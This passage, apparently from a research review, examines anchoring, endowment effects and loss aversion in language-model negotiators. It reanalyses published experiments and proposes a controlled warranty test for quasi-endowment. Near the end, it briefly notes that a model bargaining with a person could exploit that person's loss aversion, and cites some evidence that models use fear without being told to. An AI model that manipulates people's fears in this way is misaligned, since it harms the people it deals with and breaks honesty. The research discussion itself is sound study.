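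Malberg and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Their prompt described two assets, one that had recently risen by 10% to 50% and one that had fallen, and asked which the manager would rather sell. On average, the models strongly preferred to sell the one that had fallen, and GPT-4o scored −0.84 on a scale where −1 means always selling the fallen asset. But the prompt described recent price movements, not gains or losses since purchase. A model that expects recent trends to continue would sell the falling asset, and Ouyang and Sui found that their traders did expect this.

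Selling a winner or a loser can also be the right decision. In a scenario from *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), one asset has gained $15 and another has lost $15. The two have the same expected return, but selling the loser saves $0.45 in tax, so a model should sell the loser. In another scenario, an asset that has risen by 20% has just lost a major contract and its profit margins are shrinking, so a model should sell the winner. A model that always sells winners or always sells losers would fail one of these scenarios. Using both prevents a researcher from mistaking a sound decision for a bias.

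### How both results can hold

A model can show both a reversed endowment gap and a disposition effect, because the two come from different comparisons. The endowment gap compares an owner with a non-owner, while the disposition effect compares owners whose holdings have gained value with owners whose holdings have lost value. It can ask too little whenever it sells and still ask a bit more for something that has fallen in value than for something that has risen.

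The model that estimates a mug's fair price at $6.50, and so sells for $5.20 and buys for $7.80, might also adjust its selling price for what it paid. If it paid more than the fair price, it would raise its selling price by a tenth of the difference, and if it paid less, it would lower it by a tenth. It would then ask $5.55 for a mug it bought for $10 and $4.95 for one it bought for $4. It would accept less for the mug that had gained value than for the one that had lost value, but both selling prices are well below the $7.80 it would pay as a buyer.

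Tak and colleagues' prompts gave the model no purchase price, because the item was either a gift or something the model had bought for an unstated sum. The prompts also set no goal, while Ouyang and Sui told their traders to maximise their final wealth. Such an instruction might reduce any tendency to favour the other side without removing the influence of past prices.

The two experiments also used largely different models, so a single model may not have both tendencies. If one did, the effect on its principal would depend on what the goods had cost. The model would lose part of the profit on stock that had gained value by selling it too low. On stock that had lost value, the influence of the purchase price would partly offset the model's tendency to sell low. If that influence were strong enough, the model would reject offers that its principal should accept.

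## Opening offers as reference points

Ouyang and Sui's traders seem to have judged market prices against what they had paid for their shares. In a negotiation, someone may judge an offer against a number the other side has named. If a shopkeeper first asks $90 for a lamp, $70 can feel like a saving to a customer who would otherwise have thought it expensive.

A high opening offer can also raise the final price without acting as a reference point. The customer's own estimate of the lamp's value may move towards $90, which is called anchoring. She may reasonably take the figure as a clue to what the shopkeeper paid. And if they usually settle halfway between their offers, a higher opening raises the midpoint even if neither changes how much they value the lamp.

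In most tests with language models, the final price tracks the opening offer, often closely. It is much less clear how much of this is bias, because the models usually choose their own openings.

### A scale for comparing prices

An opening of $60 may be greedy for one item and generous for another. To compare negotiations, researchers can place each price on a scale across the bargaining zone:

position = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

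The scale runs from the seller's reservation price at 0, where the seller gains nothing from the deal, to the buyer's reservation price at 1, where the buyer gains nothing. An opening offer can be above 1 if the seller asks for more than the buyer would pay.

Suppose the lamp cost the shopkeeper $30 and is worth $70 to the customer, so the zone is $40 wide. The shopkeeper opens at $60, a position of 0.75. The customer offers $40 (0.25), and they settle halfway, at $50 (0.5). If the shopkeeper opens at $80 instead (1.25) and the customer again offers $40, the halfway price is $60 (0.75). Each extra dollar in the opening has added 50 cents to the price.

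Most studies report the correlation between opening offers and final prices, which measures how consistently the two rise together, not how much the opening changes the price. If each extra dollar in the opening offer always added ten cents to the final price, the correlation would be 1, even though the opening had little effect on the price.

### NegotiationArena and its rerun

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models bargain in text. In 100 games, GPT-4 played both a seller with a production cost between 20 and 40 and a buyer willing to pay between 60 and 80. Neither side knew the other's figure, and the seller always opened. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.716, which Bianchi and colleagues interpret as anchoring.

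Bianchi and colleagues also found that each new offer tended to be close to the midpoint of the two before it. People often split the difference too, but GPT-4 did something similar even when it made no sense. In a variant where the buyer valued the item at about ten times its cost, the buyer's counteroffer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of games, compared with 11% in the ordinary version. For example, a buyer with a limit of 300 might respond to an asking price of 50 by offering 60, which anchoring on 50 does not explain. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 believed it had to meet the other side in the middle, so at least some of its behaviour looks more like a misapplied convention than a distorted estimate of value.

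Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the experiment with newer models, using the 0 to 1 scale. When each model played against itself, the rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many final prices were almost the same as the opening price. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Claude's correlation from 0.71 to 0.90 and Gemini's from 0.90 to 0.92.

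Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring. But a final price equal to the opening may only mean that the buyer accepted at once. Their sellers often opened at 50, and every buyer could pay at least 60, so accepting that price always brought a profit of at least 10. A buyer that accepts at once may be too eager to agree without having changed its estimate of the item's value. Any counteroffers would be a better test for anchoring.

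The scale can also create a correlation between opening and final positions by itself. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45. With a seller's cost of 20 and a buyer's limit of 60, the opening and final positions are 0.75 and 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. Both positions fall although neither price has changed, because both are calculated from the same cost and limit. This is a real risk here because the sellers' openings clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5, whatever the item had cost them.

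Using the prices themselves avoids this problem but introduces another, because a seller with higher costs has good reason to open higher and settle higher. Regressing the final price on the opening price while controlling for both limits would deal with both problems. Bianchi and colleagues describe their correlation as one between prices rather than positions, so the rise from 0.716 to 0.91 is not evidence that newer models anchor more strongly.

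Ríos and colleagues also varied the width of the bargaining zone from 10 to 90. The seller earned more than the buyer in narrow zones and less in wide ones, with profits equal at a width of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that Gemini attaches a higher subjective value to the item when it is the seller, which would resemble an endowment effect. A fixed markup would explain the pattern just as well. If every game ends in a deal, equal profits in a zone of 50 mean a price 25 above cost. A seller that cannot see the buyer's limit and always earns about 25 will take more than half of a narrow zone and less than half of a wide one, whether or not owning the item raises its value to the seller.

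### Telling sellers to open high

Experimenters can test cause and effect more directly by varying the seller's opening offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated two negotiations over each of 161 items from a dataset of online classified advertisements. In one of the two, they instructed the seller to start above its target price. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B each played both sides.

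The buyer's score was 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at an assumed maximum, which the models were not told and which served only for scoring. In one negotiation over a flat, the seller's target was $2,550, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the assumed maximum was $2,244, so a drop of 0.1 in the buyer's score meant paying about $71 more.

The instruction to open high lowered the buyer's average score by about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the model. That would be roughly $270 to $450 on the flat. All four declines were statistically significant.

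The higher opening offer may not account for the whole difference in final price. Without special instructions, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 for the flat and settled at $2,150. When Takenami and colleagues asked it to use the anchoring effect, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200, but the final price rose by $300, because the seller conceded $300 instead of $400. The instruction may have made the seller a tougher negotiator throughout. A cleaner test would fix the first price and leave the rest of the seller's prompt unchanged.

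Buyers' satisfaction changed little when sellers opened high, even though the buyers paid more. After each negotiation, the models answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. As a buyer, GPT-4o rated the process 5.42 on average when the seller opened high, up from 5.30, and the outcome 5.00, up from 4.96. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers were slightly less satisfied with the outcome, but the drop was small compared with the extra money they paid.

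Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers felt successful because they had talked the seller down from a higher price. The opening offer would then be a reference point, and the buyer would judge the deal by how far the price fell below it. But their own example does not fit this explanation, because the GPT-4o buyer of the flat rated the process and the relationship higher when the seller opened high, even though it won a reduction of only $300, compared with $400 when the seller did not. The seller's tone may have mattered more. Such ratings may also be a poor guide to a model's choices, as in Marks and Vollberg's test.

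### Reasoning as a protection

Takenami and colleagues then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model, either OpenAI's o1 or Alibaba's QwQ, and kept the seller the same. They also tried warning the buyer that the seller was using an anchor. The table shows how far each buyer's score fell from its score against a seller without the anchoring instruction.

| Buyer | Score against ordinary seller | Fall when seller opened high | Fall when buyer was also warned |
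|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. It resisted the tactic better than GPT-4o only when warned. QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning, and when warned it lost nothing on average. Because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, comparing those two gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, which may differ in many other ways.

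Comparing only the final prices would exaggerate o1's resistance to the anchor. In one negotiation over the flat, where the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer had been warned, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950. But o1 was a tougher buyer even against an ordinary seller, by 0.25 points, or about $180 on this flat, so some of the $450 difference is unrelated to the anchor.

On this evidence, reasoning does not reliably protect models. o1 needed a warning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the highest correlation in Ríos and colleagues' rerun. All these models were old by late 2026.

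### When the opening carries information

A supply-chain experiment shows how misleading a high correlation can be. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against itself. A buyer and a seller had to agree on an order quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

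The correlations within each level of demand do not support the conclusion that buyers' openings are far stronger anchors than sellers'. Pooled across demand levels, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.911 when the buyer opened and only 0.164 when the seller opened.

| | All negotiations | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer opened** | | | |
| Quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
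| Payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| **Seller opened** | | | |
| Quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

Buyers who expected high demand opened at 77.8 units on average, and those who expected low demand opened at 41.6. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60, so the order that maximizes joint profit equals average demand, which was 80 units in the high-demand case and 40 in the low. Opening and final quantities would be very highly correlated even between unbiased negotiators, because both follow demand.

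Sellers could not see demand and opened at 60.5 units on average, close to halfway between the two demand levels. The final quantity then moved up when demand was high and down when it was low, which weakened the overall correlation between sellers' openings and final quantities. When Liang and Xu analyse the two demand levels separately, the gap between the buyers' and sellers' correlations mostly disappears. At high demand, the seller's opening correlates more strongly with the final quantity than the buyer's does.

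The payment is better evidence of anchoring, because it determines how the two sides split the profit and its correlations remain at 0.48 or more within each level of demand. But these figures still combine nine models and four settings for how quickly each side's profit shrank with delay. Both sides knew these settings, so a buyer whose profit shrank slowly had reason to open with a low payment and settle on one. A model that bargains hard will do the same. Larger orders also cost more in total. Any of these could produce a correlation between the opening and final payments without an anchoring bias.

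Going first made little difference overall. Buyers received 54.1% of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. This is evidence against a large general advantage for the side that opens, but it does not rule out anchoring, since an unambitious first offer can hurt whoever makes it.

### Openings and preferences

If opening offers matter only because they reflect what each side wants, the final price should follow the parties' preferences too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They had two copies of the model negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, car model and warranty, and randomly varied how much each side cared about each term.

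Across 123 deals for a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price either party proposed, but only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models adjust from an opening anchor instead of working out which trades would serve them best.

This makes it unlikely that the opening predicted the final price just because both reflected the same preferences. But the prompts may explain some of the pattern. They sorted each side's preferences into critical, important and flexible terms, so two buyers that put different weight on price could get the same instruction about it. They also emphasised reaching a deal and included an instruction to consider accepting reasonable offers. A model that follows these instructions will often settle near the first reasonable price, whether or not that price has changed its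 valuation of the car.

The prompts also included an example of a truck at around $35,000. Buyers could pay between $20,000 and $45,000 and sellers could accept between $25,000 and $55,000, so $35,000 is the midpoint of the range open to both. Cosentino and colleagues suspect that models rely too much on specific numbers in the prompt or the conversation. Researchers could test this by changing the example to $28,000 and checking whether the opening offers fall.

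### Setting the opening at random

All these difficulties arise because other factors, such as costs, demand, patience or the prompt, can affect both the opening offer and the final price. An experimenter can prevent this by choosing the opening offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers started at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. This is better evidence that opening offers affect prices, but it does not show whether the buyer was anchored, drew a reasonable inference from the offer or met the seller halfway.

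Comparing final prices also leaves out the negotiations that fail. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports an experiment in which human entrepreneurs and investors bargained over shares in a company. Investors who opened with higher demands received larger shares when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. A test of models should therefore record how often each opening offer ends in impasse, as well as the price of each deal reached.

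*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses random openings on a larger scale. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has 13 language models negotiate against the same program. The program draws its first price at random, and each side opens in half the games. Every model plays the same 1,800 games with the same limits and random draws, so no model gains an advantage by facing gentler openings. In NegotiationArena's self-play games, by contrast, changing the model changes both the opening and the response to it.

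To measure anchoring, a researcher would compare the same model in games that differ only in the opening offer. None of the benchmark's six headline measures makes this comparison, but the benchmark's design could support it with two precautions.

The program's later offers depend on its opening offer, because in each round it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit. Suppose a program selling an item has a limit of $60 and moves 30% of the remaining distance each time, with no random variation. After opening at $100, it asks for $88 and then $79.60. After opening at $90, it asks for $81 and then $74.70. A buyer that always accepts the third price pays $4.90 more after the higher opening, even if the opening has no influence on its decisions. The buyer's first counteroffer is a better measure of the opening's influence than the final price, because the program has not yet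 made any concessions.

The second precaution is to tell the buyer that the opening came from a lottery and has nothing to do with the seller's limit. Otherwise, the buyer can reasonably treat a high price as a sign of high costs. If its counteroffer still rises with the opening, it is probably either anchored or splitting the difference. Asking it to estimate the seller's lowest acceptable price before it makes a counteroffer would help separate the two, because anchoring should shift both the estimate and the offer, while splitting the difference should shift only the offer.

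### Anchoring without loss aversion

Even clear evidence of anchoring would be only weak evidence of loss aversion, because an anchor can change a model's estimate of value even when the model weighs gains and losses equally or has no reference point. Loss aversion is one of four rival explanations for a negotiator's offers, and a link between the first price and the last is not enough to establish it.

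Evidence that the opening had become the buyer's reference point would not be enough to show loss aversion. Suppose the shopkeeper opens at $80 for the lamp that is worth $70 to the customer. If $80 becomes her reference point, every price she is likely to agree to counts as a gain, and λ multiplies only losses. If we apply the carpenter's formula to the buyer, with a weight of m = 0.5 on the reference point and no deal worth zero, the most she would pay rises from $70 to about $73. An opening of $100 would raise it to $80. Both limits are the same whether her λ is 1 or 3.

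Because the shopkeeper is attached to his own opening offer of $80, any lower price is a loss to him, and a higher λ does make him hold out for more. But like the carpenter, he could also hold out at λ = 1, simply because he cares about the figure.

Researchers test for loss aversion by comparing behaviour above and below a reference point. This test rarely works when the reference point is an opening offer, because negotiators hardly ever settle beyond it, although GPT-4 buyers occasionally offer more than the seller asked.

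## Concessions and terms already won

After the opening offers, loss aversion could affect how much each side concedes and when. A negotiator who feels each concession as a loss should concede reluctantly, and one who has come to regard a tentatively agreed term as her own should demand a lot in return for giving it up. Researchers have measured how several language models concede, but no one seems to have tested the second effect, quasi-endowment, directly in models yet.

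### Size, timing and rigidity

The size of a concession is the difference between a negotiator's consecutive offers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) counts both a seller's price cut and a buyer's higher bid as positive concessions, so the same measure works for either role. Timing is when the concessions come, and rigidity is how much of the negotiation passes with little or no movement.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe all three with an S-shaped curve, which they fit separately to the buyer's and the seller's offers:

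y(x) = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in round x. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the curve can describe someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. The parameter d is the middle of the range of offers, and b is half its width. The parameter a sets the pace and is negative for a seller whose price is falling, and c shifts the fast phase earlier or later.

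A seller with d = $235,000, b = $5,000, a = −0.66 and c = −1.98 asks for about $239,300, $237,900, $235,000, $232,100, $230,700 and $230,200 over six rounds. The two largest concessions, about $2,900 each, come in the middle.

Shah and colleagues derive two indices from the curve. Burstiness (τ) reflects the peak speed of concession, which on the raw curve is |a| × b, or $3,300 a round for this seller. To calculate τ, they first rescale a and b to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations they fitted, then multiply them. The same seller would therefore get a different τ in another set of negotiations.

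The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) depends on the pace and on the number of rounds, T:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

The fast phase, during which the negotiator concedes at no less than two thirds of the peak speed, has length 1.32/|a|. For this seller it lasts two of the six rounds, so her CRI is 0.67. A CRI near 1 means a short burst of concessions between long periods of holding firm, and a CRI near 0 means steady concessions throughout.

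Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe CRI as the share of turns in which a negotiator repeats an offer or refuses to concede. By that definition the same seller scores 0, because each of her offers is lower than the last. The formula also gives no reliable CRI for a negotiator who never moves. With b = 0 the curve is flat whatever the value of a, so the fitted pace and the CRI could be almost anything. The negotiations averaged only about five or six turns, which leaves very few offers for fitting four parameters. Both indices describe the path of offers only roughly, and neither measures reluctance directly.

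### People and four models in a house sale

Shah and colleagues used the curve to compare four small OpenAI models with people negotiating the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so the middle of the bargaining zone was $230,000. The human data came from an earlier experiment. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The table shows the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

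| | Median price | τ, buyer | τ, seller | CRI, buyer | CRI, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People settled in the middle, while three of the four models settled at or near the seller's minimum. Restricting the negotiators to numerical offers changed the models' median prices by at most $500.

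The model sellers sold for less than human sellers, although their burstiness was about the same and they were only a little less rigid, apart from GPT-4o mini, which was slightly more rigid. Burstiness and rigidity describe the shape of the concession path but not the quality of the final price, so a seller can time concessions much as people do and still concede the whole bargaining zone.

The buyers' indices differ much more from the human ones, but they are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini's buyer has a CRI near zero, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that it gives in too easily. But its offers hardly moved from around $225,000, and its median deal was at that same price, the best any buyer could get, so it was not giving in. The low score may instead come from fitting a curve to offers that were almost flat.

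The prices could result from the models following their instructions. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print come from a follow-up experiment and give the buyer a target of $225,000, which is also the lowest price the seller may accept. If the main experiment used the same target, a buyer that insists on it and a seller that accepts any price within its limit will settle at $225,000 even if neither is loss-averse.

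The printed seller prompts contain two possible reference points, the $155,000 the seller paid for the house and the $240,000 asking price. Every price in the bargaining zone is well above the purchase price but below the asking price, so it could count as a large gain or as a loss. A seller who held out because of the asking price would not readily accept $225,000. But Shah and colleagues did not vary either figure, and a seller who also dreaded having no deal might accept $225,000 while still feeling the loss.

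In the follow-up experiment, Shah and colleagues changed how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1 nano's was $233,800 or more in all six, even when the buyer had the stronger position. It had settled at $228,500 in the original version, so which end of the zone its prices fall near depends heavily on the prompt. Shah and colleagues report no human results for these scenarios.

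### Why slow concessions can be a good sign

A model can also concede far too much. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model acting as a buyer had a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. Before any negotiation training, it opened at $209 and ended up accepting $275, conceding the entire $66 difference without gaining anything.

More capable models sometimes concede more slowly and get better results. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the providers' flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 2.75 for the weakest tier. The flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit before counting the cost of delay, while the weakest tier captured 91.0%. The flagship models never accepted a contract that lost money for one side, but the weakest tier did so in 19.2% of cases. Liang and Xu suggest that the stronger models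 use the extra rounds to search for a better contract.

### Offers that move backwards

Some models take back concessions they have made. A clear example comes from AgoraBench, the set of simulated markets in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, where two older models bargained over a camera. GPT-4o mini, the buyer, had a budget of $500, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the seller, opened at $550. The buyer bid $480. When the seller came down to $515, the buyer lowered its bid to $475, and when the seller came down to $500, the buyer lowered its bid to $450. The seller refused, the buyer went back to $480, and the seller accepted.

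The researchers call such reversals atypical of human bargaining and associate them with smaller models. One dialogue cannot show how common they are, but we can use it to check what a reference point could explain.

A buyer with a stable reference point could make these bids as a tactic. Anyone willing to pay $480 would rather pay $450, and a seller who has just dropped the price by $35 may seem ready to drop it further. The stable reference point doesn't help explain the bids, because it doesn't change the most the buyer would pay.

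A moving reference point does not explain the bids well either. Suppose the carpenter's formula applies to this buyer, with the camera worth $500, m = 0.5, λ = 2 and a value of zero for no deal. The buyer's limit is then below $480 only if its reference price is below $460. The seller's asking price could not have set the limit that low, because the seller never asked for less than $500. If the reference price is instead the buyer's own latest bid, the limit after the $450 bid would be $475, yet the next bid was $480.

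The buyer may simply have started haggling from scratch each turn. In its written reasoning before each of the two lower bids, it compared the seller's price with its budget and decided to push for less, without mentioning its earlier bids.

The seller's behaviour was closer to what drift in the reference point would predict. It rejected $480 at first, then accepted the same price after hearing $450, when $480 may have looked like an improvement. But it had also lowered its own price to $500 in the meantime, and any seller growing more willing to settle might have done the same.

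Newer models sometimes have a good reason to withdraw a concession. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models bargained over the price of a single item. In one version they could exchange up to six messages, and the last could only accept or reject, so an offer in the fifth message was final. When both sides knew each other's limits, GPT-5.1 made a final offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded a larger share than in its previous proposal. When they knew only that a profitable deal existed, it made five final offers and raised its demand in two.

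These counts are small, but the tactic is sound against an opponent who cares only about money and so prefers a small profit to none. It would be riskier against someone who already regarded the earlier, better offer as hers, because she might refuse a lower but still profitable one.

GPT-5.1 seldom refused poor offers. In the four-message version with full information, 28 of its 30 negotiations ended in a deal. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1 for an equal split. The average was 0.24, the score of a 94-to-6 split. This is evidence against a strong tendency to reject disappointing terms, at least when the model is prompted to maximise its own gain. But the average covers all the deals, not only those in which an offer had become worse.

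The rules of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market forbid reversing concessions. In one negotiation, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a shipper, raised its offers from $2,800 to $2,975 over five turns before the carrier rejected the last one. These rising offers do not show what the model would have done under looser rules.

### Trading chips

A negotiator who is attached to what she has should be slow to trade it away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a trading game in which three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. The experimenters drew each player's private value for every other colour from between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse.

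The 216 human participants played in groups of three for real money. The researchers then repeated the same games with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, so each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The Bayesian agents are conventional programs that infer the other players' values from the trades they accept or refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected profit.

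In the version with three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% of the maximum possible gains and people captured 59%. The Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80% depending on the number of colours, and Gemini did worst, with 42% to 45%.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals with different proposals. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and tended to gain little or even lose from their proposals. Copies of GPT-4o accepted most of these trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their partners often refused.

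An endowment effect predicts the opposite of what the language models did. Suppose a chip is worth 40 cents to its owner. An owner who counts only money will swap it for any chip worth more than that, but one who gives double weight to what she hands over will want at least 80 cents in return. If every owner gave losses double weight, few proposals would succeed, and nobody would offer five chips for one unless they valued the one far more than the five.

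Still, the game is a weak test of the endowment effect. Its chips resemble the tokens that students traded freely in Kahneman and colleagues' study, so even people should show little attachment to them. Every player also started with the same number of each colour, so owners can't be compared with non-owners. Because the payout could not fall below zero, a player who was $1 down had nothing more to lose from another bad trade. A better test would give 20 blue chips to one player and 20 red chips to another, with the same private values, and compare the swaps they propose.

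The number of completed trades alone would be a misleading measure of endowment-like behaviour. The Bayesian agents' proposals often failed, as those of owners attached to their chips would, but they failed because the agents bargained hard. Their program gives no extra value to chips they already hold.

GPT-4o often gave up chips too readily and so missed better trades later. Qian and colleagues describe a player who gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones, then had too few red chips left for a ten-for-ten swap worth $2.

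### Giving up terms without much in return

In negotiations with several terms, models also tend to make concessions without getting much in return. Cosentino and colleagues found that their negotiators often moved towards what they thought the other side wanted without consistently gaining on the terms that mattered most to themselves. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers overall, whereas an endowment effect would make them more reluctant than buyers. When only one side knew the other's preferences, the informed side often made the concessions that brought the least in return. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

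The small model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* had a similar weakness before training. When it met resistance while dividing resources, it often conceded too much instead of protecting its high-priority items.

These results make strong quasi-endowment seem unlikely in the models tested, but they do not rule it out. A model might give up every term for too little and still require more in exchange for one it had already won than for one it had never been offered. Detecting this requires comparing the two cases.

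A search of research papers found no experiment that makes this comparison in a language model. Tak and colleagues and Malberg and colleagues compared selling and buying prices, but they assigned ownership in a single prompt, with no negotiation. The closest template for a test is the 2005 experiment in which students negotiated over a tenancy and then put a price on losing an elevator or a balcony.

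### A test for quasi-endowment

Suppose a model negotiates for a café that wants to buy an espresso machine. The seller follows a script, and the price has reached $5,000. The prompt always states that a third year of warranty is worth $300 to the café. In half the sessions, the seller tentatively agrees to the extra year in the second round and asks for nothing in return. In the other half, neither side mentions the extra year until the end.

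In the last round, the seller offers the same two contracts in every session. One includes the extra year at $5,000, and the other leaves it out at a lower price. The researcher varies the price cut from $100 to $600 in steps of $50 and restarts from the saved conversation each time so that the model cannot see its earlier choices. The cut at which the model switches to the contract without the extra year is the price it accepts for giving up the year. This avoids asking for a "minimum" price, as Tak and colleagues did.

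A model that counts only money will switch at $300 in both conditions. If winning the extra year early makes it part of the reference point, with m = 0.5 and λ = 2 as before, giving it up means losing $300 in monetary value plus another $300 in weighted loss. Each dollar off the price is worth $1.50, because it also counts as a gain. The model therefore demands a price cut of 600/1.5 = $400. If it never had the extra year, the warranty and the price cut are both gains with the same weight, so it demands $300. The $100 difference is the quasi-endowment effect.

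This difference disappears at λ = 1, when the weighted loss is $150 and the demand is 450/1.5 = $300, so a reference point alone could not produce a gap between these two conditions. If the early agreement moved the reference point only halfway, the demand would be $350. A generally generous model would still show the effect. If it settled for 20% less in both conditions, it would demand $320 and $240, a gap of $80.

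Winning the extra warranty year early could raise the price cut the buyer demands for giving it up, for reasons other than loss aversion. It draws attention to the warranty, so a third condition should have the seller discuss the warranty for just as long in the second round without agreeing to the extra year. The buyer may also penalize a seller who withdraws a promise, so in a fourth condition the seller agrees to the extra year but the manufacturer later forces the change. The table shows the price cut expected under each explanation. The $50 effects of attention and of a penalty are only illustrative.

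| Explanation | Won early, seller withdraws it | Won early, manufacturer forces the change | Discussed but not agreed | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Quasi-endowment, λ = 2 | $400 | $400 | $300 | $300 |
| Attention to the warranty | $350 | $350 | $350 | $300 |
| Penalty for a broken promise | $350 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

Prompts in the warranty test must not tell the model to hold on to what it has. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games among fifteen agents, in which one agent held an imaginary sum of money and another asked for some of it. The holder's identity explained about half the variation in how much changed hands, while the asker's explained about 2%. But the holder's prompt told it to keep the money, so some of the variation may reflect how strictly each model obeyed. Every prompt in the warranty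 test should instead ask for the best overall value for the café and explain that no term is binding until both sides sign.

The rest of the conversation also has to match across the four conditions. The seller should make the same price offers in each, so that the model never makes another concession in exchange for the extra year. Every prompt should state what the warranty costs the seller. Otherwise, an early agreement could suggest that it is cheap to provide. The researcher should also reverse the order of the two contracts in half the sessions.

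Because the $300 value is stated, a reasoning model may compare it with the price cut and switch at $300 every time. That would be useful to know about agents whose principals put a dollar value on every term, but many principals will not. A second version could replace the figure with facts about repair costs, kept the same in every condition. The right price would then be uncertain, but any difference between the conditions would still come from the history of the negotiation.

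If the price demanded has a standard deviation of $100 across sessions, the researcher needs about 63 sessions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a $50 difference at the 5% significance level. The researcher should also repeat the test with other terms, such as free delivery or a later payment date, because hundreds of sessions about one warranty would show only how the model treats that warranty.

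## When the other side is a person

Most of the opponents so far have been other models or programs. A model bargaining with a person could try to use that person's loss aversion, for instance by warning a buyer what he will lose if the talks fail, or by letting a tenant get used to a free parking space before asking more rent for it. Whether a model can do this, whether it does so without instructions, and whether it gets a better deal as a result are separate questions. There is good evidence that models can change what people choose and some evidence that they use fear without being told to, but almost none on how much of the effect depends on loss aversion.

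### How people bargain with a model

People bargain a little differently when they know the other side is a model. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Player 1 makes an offer. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes the next offer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes the final offer. A third refusal leaves both with nothing. Each round of delay multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

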